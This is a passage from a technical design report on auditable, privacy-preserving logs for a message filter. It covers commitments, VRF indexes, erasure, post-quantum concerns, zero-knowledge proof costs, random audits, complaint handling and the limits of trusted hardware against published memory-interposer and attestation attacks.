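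A filter's operator could hide the lengths of messages up to 2,000 bytes by using one circuit for all of them. But judging by Zhang and colleagues' timings for Microsoft's rules, a 100-byte message would then take about 44 times as long to prove. Three size classes would avoid much of the extra proving time, though readers of the log would learn each message's class.

The operator can hide how long each proof took by publishing all of a day's proofs together at a fixed time the next morning. This needs no extra computation, but complaints that depend on the proofs have to wait. If one proof takes unusually long, the operator should delay the whole batch instead of publishing that proof separately.

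The rule number is often more revealing than the length, because some rules might cover threats, debt collection or sexual content. The rule number should stay inside its commitment unless Alice chooses to open it, and a public proof should cover the whole policy without revealing which rule matched.

The exact time can also identify a message. If Alice shows an ombudsman that the filter withheld something at 09:12:31, someone with the dentist's sending records could work out who had written to her. The operator could commit to the date, hour and precise time separately, so that Alice can open only as much as she needs. If the operator stores every salt, the two extra fields add 3.2 gigabytes a day.

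### Small groups in published totals

Daily totals can expose individuals when they cover only a few people. If one rule matches threats in Faroese and its total for the day is 1, the person who sent such a threat learns that the filter stopped it. A spammer could deliberately test the filter this way by writing a message that only a rarely used rule would match.

The operator could leave out totals below 20, but this does not help if readers can subtract the other totals from the overall figure. The operator could instead combine rare rules into larger categories or add random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hide a single Faroese message fairly well and make no practical difference to a total of 5 million. If one person might account for many of the messages in a category, the noise has to be larger.

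Noise makes the total harder to verify. The product of the Pedersen commitments to the day's decisions opens only to the exact total. To publish a noisy total, the operator would have to prove in zero knowledge that the published figure equals the exact total plus noise that the operator could not choose. Otherwise an operator that withheld too many messages could blame the difference on the noise.

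### Looking up a record without attracting attention

Alice's lookup can be revealing even if nobody else can read the reply. If she normally ignores the log but then checks it five times in one evening, the operator may guess that she is preparing a complaint. Someone who controls her home router, such as an abusive partner, may notice the traffic too.

An app that checks automatically once a day hides this if it downloads the same amount of data each time and keeps it for Alice to read later. For 10 million people with 64-slot records, the daily replies total 33 gigabytes, compared with 50 gigabytes for the messages. The openings add to the 33 gigabytes and also need padding.

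An anonymous connection helps hide Alice's identity when she fetches signed roots, but not when she fetches her own record, because she has to log in for that. McMillion says that in a system with many servers, a user's own server may act as an anonymising proxy when the user queries someone else's log. The proxy sees who is asking, but suitable encryption keeps it from seeing what they ask for.

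An ombudsman does not need to contact the log. In McMillion's draft, users of an anonymous messaging service can look up their own record and send the complete proof to the people they write to, who verify it themselves. Alice can likewise give her proof to the ombudsman, so the operator does not learn about the complaint until the ombudsman raises it.

Private information retrieval would hide even which record someone requests. In its basic form, the server must process the whole database for every query, because skipping a record would reveal that the query was not for it. With 10 million queries a day over a 640-megabyte tree, the server would process 6.4 petabytes a day. This would add little privacy to a filter's log, because the operator already knows what is in Alice's record, and automatic checks hide whether she is interested in it.

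The main defences have these costs in the running example:

| Defence | What it hides | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| A record for every account | Days without messages | 192 MB on a day when 3 million people receive nothing |
| 2 million fake recipients | The number of accounts | 128 MB a day |
| 64 slots in each record | How many messages a person received | 1,728 bytes per lookup, and up to 6.4 times the proving |
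| One circuit for up to 2,000 bytes | Message length | About 44 times the proving time for a 100-byte message |
| Date, hour and precise time in separate fields | The exact time when Alice opens only the date | 3.2 GB of salts a day |
| A daily check by every app | Who is interested in their record | 33 GB of replies a day, plus openings |

### Erasing data from a log that only grows

A log that outsiders can check must not change, but privacy laws often give people the right to have their data erased. For key directories, McMillion proposes deleting a commitment's opening and leaving the commitment in the log.

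The index, which is Alice's VRF output, lasts longer because the protocol still needs older versions of the key directory for a limited time. The operator can remove the output from the newest version at once, but McMillion says that the operator can fully erase it only after every log entry that contains it has passed its maximum lifetime.

Each day's tree in a filter's log is finished once the operator publishes it. If Alice asks for erasure, the operator can delete her index i and commitment D but keep the hash H(i, D), which other people's proofs may need. Because D includes a random salt, the hash alone does not reveal whether the leaf was hers. After a fixed period, such as two years, the operator could delete a whole month's leaves and VRF key and keep only the daily roots.

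Deriving salts from one master key can defeat this kind of erasure. If the operator deletes Alice's salt but keeps the master key, it can recompute the salt. VRLog derives all its encryption keys from a master key, so deleting one voter's keys would not make the encrypted record permanently unreadable.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, pseudonymised data counts as personal data if someone can use additional information to link it to a person. In a joint opinion in 2014, European data protection authorities classed hashing as pseudonymisation, even with a secret key. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. Alice's index is therefore probably personal data for the operator while the operator has the VRF key, but perhaps not for a stranger with a copy of the tree. The law is less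 settled on a commitment whose salt no longer exists, but the argument that it is anonymous is much stronger than for a plain hash.

The operator cannot delete copies that others have made. McMillion advises against mirroring other organisations' key directories, partly so that each organisation can comply with privacy laws. For a filter's log, it may be better to publish only the roots and give the leaves to auditors who agree to delete them on schedule.

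Erasure can also destroy evidence. An operator that has treated Alice unfairly would benefit if her record disappeared, so operators should delete her openings early only when she asks, and her app should offer her a copy first. If the dentist asks for erasure instead, the operator has to weigh that request against Alice's need to prove what the filter did.

### If someone breaks the cryptography later

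Someone who copies the log today can wait for better methods of attack. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the US National Security Agency said on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information this way.

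The elliptic-curve VRF is the weak point in a filter's log. The public key is Y = g^x, so anyone who learned to compute discrete logarithms could find the secret x. They could then calculate Alice's index for any date and look for it in an old copy of the tree. Deleting x does not prevent this, because Y still determines x.

If the log is padded so that every account has a record every day, they would learn only that Alice had an account. If it has records only for people who received messages, they could find every day on which someone wrote to her. The operator has to add the padding before publishing the tree, because it cannot change copies that others already have.

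The commitment D would still hide the record's contents, because it relies on a hash function and a random salt. A large quantum computer could search for salts faster than an ordinary one, but using 32-byte salts instead of 16-byte ones would leave a wide security margin. Being able to compute discrete logarithms would not let the operator give Alice two valid indexes for one day either, since P and x determine P^x uniquely.

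Signatures would fail too, but the operator can prepare for this by signing all the old roots again with a newer method. Auditors can then confirm that these are the roots they already hold.

### The findings of late 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and did not publish their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they would also affect any older logs that use the same cryptography. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers.

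Outsiders cannot tell from this whether elliptic curves are affected. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the US post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. An operator designing a log that others may keep for decades should not assume elliptic curves are safe.

Two days earlier, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing separate research from Anthropic on lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several of the standards rely on problems about them that are hard to solve. NIST also plans to reconsider how long older algorithms can protect data, but it gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update.

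The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of outside cryptographers, examined the same research in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG reports that Anthropic found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest versions of the current standards, so existing attacks remain much faster. But CIRG expects researchers to improve it soon. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may offer fewer openings for attack.

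Anthropic drew similar conclusions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The company has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than in unstructured ones. In July it had also disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

### Post-quantum VRFs

Standard post-quantum replacements exist for a log's signatures but not for its VRF. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing digital signatures and methods of establishing shared keys. A VRF is neither of these, and the VRF specification, RFC 9381, covers only RSA and elliptic curves.

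Researchers have proposed post-quantum VRFs based on lattices and hash functions, but their proofs generally take kilobytes instead of 80 bytes. Many of the more efficient lattice designs use structured lattices, so the new attack could eventually affect them too. This last point is an inference, since CIRG's assessment does not cover VRFs.

Another approach is to compute the index as a keyed hash and prove in zero knowledge that the operator used the key it had committed to. The proof system must also resist quantum attacks. Recent improvements in proving hashes make this more practical, but the proofs would still be much larger than those of the elliptic-curve VRF.

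CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace one quickly. A filter's log could apply this advice by calculating two VRF outputs for each label and hashing them together:

```
i = H(V_curve, V_lattice)
```

If both VRFs guarantee a unique output, Alice still has only one valid index. An attacker would have to break both VRFs to find it. The drawback is that her lookup must contain both proofs.

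Adding a secret to the label would take much less space. Alice's phone could generate a random 32-byte secret, and the operator would use (Alice, 2026-12-04, secret) as the label. Someone who later computed x would still need the secret to find her record. The operator would have to sign a commitment to the secret when Alice registers it, since otherwise either of them could later claim she had chosen a different one. An ombudsman who handles her complaint would learn the secret, so her phone should generate a new one every month.

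## What it costs at message scale, and cheaper ways to check

The operator in the running example can commit to a day's 100 million messages in about four minutes on one processor core. Proving a neural network's decision on every one of them would occupy about 171,000 large servers all day. The table applies published speeds to each part of the log:

| Part of the log | Computing per day | Data per day | Checking per day | Hardware |
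|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments to 100 million messages | 4 minutes | 11.2 GB, private to the operator | 4 minutes in total, spread over all the phones | One core of an Apple M4 Max |
| Private indexes and tree for 10 million recipients | 76 seconds, plus 8 minutes on one processor for the VRF proofs | 640 MB | 17 minutes in total, spread over all the phones | 16 virtual processors at 2.6 GHz |
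| Rule proofs for every message | 1,157 machines all day | 3 TB | 46 processor threads all day | 16 cores per machine |
| Neural proofs for every message (zkGPT) | 171,000 machines all day | 10.9 TB | 382 verifiers all day | 192 cores and 755 GB of memory per machine |

The computing times come from these calculations:

```
Commitments     100,000,000 · 16 blocks / 7,000,000 per second  =  229 seconds
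Indexes, tree   10,000,000 records / 132,000 per second         =  76 seconds
Rule proofs     100,000,000 · 1 s / 86,400 s                    =  1,157 machines
Neural proofs   100,000,000 · 147.7 s / 86,400 s                =  170,949 machines
```

Each entry takes 16 SHA-256 blocks: nine for the message and its salt, one for each of the other four fields, and three to combine the results. The operator stores five 16-byte salts and a 32-byte commitment per entry.

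Len and colleagues measured the speeds for private indexes using an especially fast elliptic curve. An earlier system they tested took two to three times as long for each VRF operation. At that speed, the day's VRF outputs and proofs would take 32 minutes on one processor instead of 11.

With 2^26 records, or 67 million, Len and colleagues' tree alone accepted 126,000 additions per second, but the complete system, with its database and network connections, handled only about 280. That is too slow for one entry per message, which requires 1,157 a second, but fast enough for one record per recipient per day, which requires 116. The database took up about 95% of the time because they used slow transactions to keep their code simple. An operator that builds each day's tree in memory and then saves it all at once could probably avoid most of this delay.

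Lookups are less of a problem. If all 10 million apps checked their records within the same hour, the log would receive 2,778 requests per second. One query server in the same tests answered 2,240 per second, so two should be enough.

The table's figures for rule proofs are based on 1 second per message, the upper end of the estimate for Zombie's text-matching rules, and exclude the work of proving that the text matches its commitment. At 30 KB each, the proofs take up 60 times as much space as the messages. Zhang and colleagues could accept this size because their proofs never leave the local network. An auditor of a public log would have to download them continuously at 278 megabits per second.

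The figure for neural proofs could be too low or too high. The zkGPT test used 64 tokens, about half the length of a 500-byte message. But Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT hardly gets faster beyond 16 threads, because the processor spends its time waiting for memory. One proof needs 240.5 GB of memory, so a server could run three at once. If the proofs did not slow each other down, 57,000 servers would be enough. Sanjaya and colleagues' own system, zkComposer, would need about 66,000 servers for 128-token messages if each server proved one message at a time. Running GPT-2 without proofs would take about 109 servers for 64-token messages.

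### What batching and accumulation save

Checking a day's Zombie proofs one by one would keep 184 processor threads busy, and batches of 64 reduce this to 46.

Accumulation folds several proofs into one. Suppose the operator has to show that b = 3a for two hidden pairs (a, b). The verifier picks a random number γ, adds γ times the second pair to the first, and checks only the result:

```
(2, 6) and (5, 15), γ = 4:    (2 + 20, 6 + 60) = (22, 66)    3 · 22 = 66
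(2, 6) and (5, 16), γ = 4:    (2 + 20, 6 + 64) = (22, 70)    3 · 22 ≠ 70
```

If either pair is false, the check succeeds for at most one value of γ. With commitments that can be added, such as Pedersen commitments, the verifier can combine the pairs without seeing them. Folding equations that contain products leaves extra terms, so the prover has to supply a correction.

Chen and colleagues found that folding made ZKTorch's proofs at least three times smaller than those of some specialised systems. Folding proofs in parallel rather than one at a time also made proving up to six times faster. Because their method can combine any two folded proofs, an operator could probably extend it to a whole day's messages and publish a few megabytes instead of terabytes.

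Neither technique removes most of the computation, because the prover still has to run the model on every message, commit to the intermediate values and prove each operation before it can fold anything. ZKTorch's long proving times already include folding.

A single folded proof for the whole day would also be impossible to produce if the operator could not prove even one of the 100 million decisions. So the log would need a way to list exceptions, and auditors would have to monitor their number.

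### Random audits

The operator can commit to every decision but prove only a random sample:

1. The operator publishes the day's signed root, and the auditors sign it too.
2. At a fixed time afterwards, a public randomness beacon, an independent service that regularly publishes random numbers, releases a new one.
3. Everyone hashes this number together with the root and uses the result to calculate the same list of entries.
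4. The operator has until a deadline to prove that it followed the policy for each entry on the list. A missing proof counts as a violation.

The order is essential because an operator that knew the random number in advance could treat the listed messages correctly and do whatever it liked with the rest.

Calculating the list from the root alone would not be safe either. The operator could change one salt, which changes the root, and see whether the new list avoided all its false entries. If an audit has a 95% chance of catching the operator, the operator would need only about 20 attempts to avoid being caught, each taking a fraction of a millisecond. Similarly, the auditors have to sign the root before the beacon's announcement, or the operator could prepare many roots and publish whichever one gave it the best list.

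The chance of finding at least one violation follows the same formula as for test messages, 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the share of decisions that violate the policy and k is the number of entries drawn. For f = 0.1% and a 95% chance, k is 2,995. At zkGPT's speed, proving that many decisions takes about five servers instead of 171,000:

| Share of decisions that violate the policy | Violations per day | Entries to draw for a 95% chance | zkGPT servers |
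|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 2,995 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 51 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 299,572 | 512 |

The number of draws depends on the share of violations and hardly at all on the size of the service, so a service with ten times as many messages could detect the same share with the same five servers. Rule proofs for 2,995 messages would take about 50 minutes on one 16-core machine.

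Repeated audits also catch smaller violations. If the operator mistreats 1,000 messages a day, a daily audit of 2,995 entries has a 3% chance of finding one on any day, but a 95% chance of finding at least one within 100 days.

The daily records complicate the draw because they hide how many messages each recipient received. Drawing recipients and then one message from each would make messages to people who receive many less likely to be chosen. Every record has 64 slots, so the audit can draw slots instead. About five in six are empty, so it needs roughly 19,200 draws to reach 2,995 real messages. Five servers are still enough if the operator may show auditors which drawn slots are empty. Otherwise, every drawn slot needs a full proof, which requires 33 servers.

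An auditor could avoid the proofs by reading the sampled messages and running the model on them again. Rerunning it on 2,995 messages would take less than five minutes on one of these servers. But over a year the auditor would read more than a million private messages.

#### One targeted message

Random audits work well against widespread violations but offer almost no protection to an individual. If the operator makes an exception only for the message from Alice's dentist, the chance that the day's audit includes it is

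```
2,995 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.003%
```

Even if the operator withheld one of the dentist's messages every working day for a year, the audits would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. Giving each message a 50% chance of selection would require proofs for half of all messages.

Sampling only withheld messages would raise the chance to about 0.06%, but it would reveal which entries the filter withheld. It would also miss messages that the filter let through in violation of its policy.

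### Proofs on complaint

Complaints work better for targeted violations because the people affected choose which decisions to check. When the dentist asks Alice why she never confirmed her appointment, she can send the ombudsman the proof that locates her entry. The ombudsman then asks the operator for a proof of that decision, which would take about two and a half minutes on one zkGPT server. If one in 10,000 withheld messages led to a complaint, the operator would have to produce 500 proofs a day, which would take one server 20.5 hours.

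The service needs to limit complaints because they are easy to file but take a lot of server time to answer. A spammer filing ten complaints a day from each of 1,000 accounts could occupy 17 servers. With a limit of one complaint per person per month, the operator would need 570 servers if everyone used their allowance, though most people probably would not.

People can only complain about problems they notice. Alice's app can prompt her to look at withheld messages, but she will rarely investigate one that looks like ordinary spam. A company that wanted to suppress a competitor's newsletters could rely on most recipients not caring. Random audits would be more useful in that case, since newsletters go to many people.

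#### What a complaint reveals

From a request for a proof, the operator learns that someone has questioned a particular decision. It can look up the sender and recipient and may guess that they have been in contact outside the service. If the operator is Alice's employer, she may not want it to know that she is checking how it treats messages from a trade union.

If the operator published the proof beside Alice's index, the public would also learn that the person with that record had complained. So the operator should send the proof only to the ombudsman, who can publish monthly totals of complaints and failed proofs.

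Hiding a complaint from the operator is harder. The ombudsman could mix the day's 500 complaints with 2,995 entries secretly drawn at random, so that only one request in seven comes from a complaint. This hides ordinary complaints fairly well. But suppose the operator deliberately withheld the dentist's message and thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice will complain. The random draw has only a 0.003% chance of including her entry, so if the ombudsman asks about it, the request is more than 300 times as likely to come from a complaint as from the draw.

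The ombudsman can still hide some details. Asking for proofs of all ten decisions in Alice's record hides which one she questioned, but it takes ten proofs instead of one. Waiting a few weeks makes it harder to connect the request with a phone call or a visit to the dentist. If the filter uses public written rules, Alice's own phone can produce the proof, so no request is needed.

### Trusted hardware

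Trusted hardware can cover every message with a small fraction of the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in a protected area of a processor or in a protected virtual machine, where even the computer's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change it. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified.

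*WhatsApp Private Processing* uses TEEs for AI features such as summaries of unread messages, so that the company can offer them without gaining access to the text. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, a connection works in these steps:

1. The phone sends a new random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old attestation.
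2. The program in the TEE creates a pair of keys for the connection.
3. AMD's security processor signs a report that contains the software measurement, a hash of the new public key, and a hash of other evidence, including the random number.
4. The phone checks AMD's signature using a root key built into the app.
5. The phone also checks that an outside log has recorded the software and that none of it is on a list of withdrawn versions.
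6. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts its request so that only this TEE can read it.

Cloudflare keeps the outside log. For each new version of the software, Meta submits a hash, and Cloudflare returns a signature with a timestamp and a number that increases each time. Meta therefore could not give one user a special version without leaving a record. Meta notes that this is a simple log without a Merkle tree, so people must trust Cloudflare to keep it complete and show everyone the same list.

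Eligible researchers can inspect the programs behind the hashes. The AI models and their instructions stay private, so outsiders can see when these change but cannot examine them. The same is true of a secret filter when its operator publishes only a commitment to it. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the design and implementation of Private Processing, including its attestation, log proofs and choice of models.

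Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, follows a similar plan. Apple promises that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024, *11th June 2024*). The company puts its releases in an append-only log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download a release and start it on a Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also requires that staff have no special access that bypasses the privacy protections, even during a serious outage.

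#### Using it for a filter's log

Both systems exist mainly to keep the company from reading people's data. A filter's operator reads the messages anyway, so here the hardware has a different task, which is to show that the declared filter made each decision. The program in the TEE could create a signing key when it starts, have the processor attest to it, and then sign every entry:

```
attestation = Sign(processor key, hash of filter program,
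                   K, filter's public key)

entry       = Sign(filter's secret key, C5, C2, K, time)
```

K is the commitment to the model, C5 to the message and C2 to the decision. Anyone who checks the attestation once can then check any number of entries with an ordinary signature. To save space, the program could sign one Merkle root for thousands of entries.

The attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it works as intended. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, makes this distinction explicitly. Auditors still have to read the code, and senders still need receipts.

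Rules that depend on earlier messages need extra protection. If a rule withholds a stranger's fourth message within an hour, the operator could reset the count by restarting the program. To prevent this, the program would have to check its stored count against the public log each time it started.

#### Overhead

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how much confidential computing slows down large language models. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they tested speed but not security. On Nvidia's B200 graphics processors, well-configured protected systems produced about 1–3% less output than unprotected ones, while those running standard software produced 30–40% less.

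Much of the difference came from communication with the graphics processor. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer to send because the TEE had to use an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, the protected system took 2.41 times as long as a result. Sending all the instructions as one package reduced the difference to 4%.

A filter may not reach the best figures automatically, because it reads a whole message and produces a single decision. Asad and Grunseid found higher losses for work with long inputs and short outputs when several graphics processors shared a model. A small classifier that fits on one graphics processor avoids that problem. If the operator's filter needed 109 servers and the same percentages applied, protection would add about three servers when well configured and about 73 if it reduced output by 40%.

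#### Physical attacks since 2025

To cheat, an operator has to make its server attest to the declared filter while running a different one. Several recent attacks make this possible.

Server TEEs encrypt the data they store in memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack, first disclosed in 2025, that exploits this. They placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket to record the encrypted values. While signing an attestation, the processor repeatedly read from a small table of numbers, and which entry it read each time depended on part of the secret key. By matching the recorded values to the table entries, they recovered the key from a single signature.

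The equipment cost less than $1,000. With an Intel attestation key, Chuang and colleagues could use unprotected computers to sign false reports. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation by using a genuine report from another machine. A filter's operator could therefore extract one key and use it to vouch for a whole data centre of ordinary servers.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found a cheaper method that interferes with memory writes. Their interposer causes an error that makes the memory module discard a write, then hides the warning from the processor. The old data still decrypts correctly, so the processor does not detect the missing write. On Intel's TDX, they used this to replace their own program's measurement with that of a legitimate one. The parts cost $159, and an attacker can install the device in minutes. The effects on AMD's equivalent were more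 limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Intel and AMD responded to DDRop by saying that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat models. They said the same about TEE.fail and two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports. Software updates will not solve the problem, because *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that varying the encrypted values requires new hardware. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Intel's older technology for personal computers did vary the encrypted values, but it protected much less memory.

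This limitation matters more for a filter's log than for many other uses. *AMD SEV-SNP* assumes that the company hosting a server will protect it physically, but not that the company can be trusted with control of the software. If the filter's operator owns the servers, people have to trust the operator not to open them.

Meta acknowledges physical attacks and lists several defences, including guarding its data centres and sending requests through an outside relay so that an attacker cannot direct a chosen person's request to a tampered machine. A filter's operator can't easily offer the same protection because it has to know who each message is for, so it could send Alice's messages to a tampered TEE and everyone else's to genuine ones.

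The operator could rent servers from an independent cloud provider instead, but an ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second statement, signed by a security chip that the provider vouches for, to show that the server is in the provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* similarly relies on an organisation's endorsement. A stricter check would accept only listed processors, which would prevent the operator from using a key extracted from a machine elsewhere. These measures help only if the provider refuses to cooperate with the operator.

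#### Attacks through software

Some attacks do not require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that changes how an AMD processor routes data, so that its security processor sets up memory protection on a device the attacker controls instead of in the real memory. The setup appears to succeed, but the protection is missing. Malicious system software can then read and change a protected virtual machine or forge valid attestation reports.

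*SKYFALL* extracts data from AMD's protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. An operator who obtained the filter's signing key this way could sign decisions the filter never made. The attack also recovers decrypted processor updates. AMD has assigned the vulnerability the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

Attestation can fail even when the processor is secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can let a phone verify a genuine server and then divert the phone's connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects Private Processing, where phones send secret data over such connections. It matters less for signed log entries, which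 people can check without connecting to the server that produced them.

### What each approach asks people to trust

These methods differ in whom people have to trust and in which violations they are likely to miss:

| Method | People have to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every decision | The proof system, and the auditors who compile the circuit | No logged decision, if these are sound |
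| Random proofs | The same, plus the randomness beacon and the auditors who sign the root in time | A few targeted messages |
| Proofs on complaint | The proof system and auditors, plus an ombudsman who keeps the complaint private | Decisions that nobody questions |
| An auditor who reads a sample | The auditor's honesty and discretion | A few targeted messages |
| Trusted hardware | The chip manufacturer, and everyone with physical access to the server | Any number of decisions, if the operator forges attestations |

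Ansari reviews 20 methods for governing AI systems in use and reaches a similar conclusion. Commercial technology exists for 15 of them, but their practical readiness depends on a cooperative company running the system. None was adequate against a highly capable state running it. An ordinary filter operator has fewer resources than a state, but it could easily afford DDRop's $159 of parts.

Zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen decisions could make trusted hardware more credible. The TEE would sign every decision, and the operator would also prove about 3,000 of them each day. If the operator forged attestations to run a different filter on everyone's messages, the two filters would probably disagree often enough for these proofs to expose the forgery. Proving decisions when people complain would cover cases like Alice's, where the operator might forge only one attestation. This arrangement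 would need roughly six zkGPT servers in addition to the TEE servers.

The filter in the TEE would have to use the same whole-number model as the proofs. The proof system would also have to be independent of the hardware. If the operator generated the proofs with a secret that existed only inside the same TEE, such as one from a trusted setup, someone who broke the TEE could forge both the proofs and the TEE's attestations.
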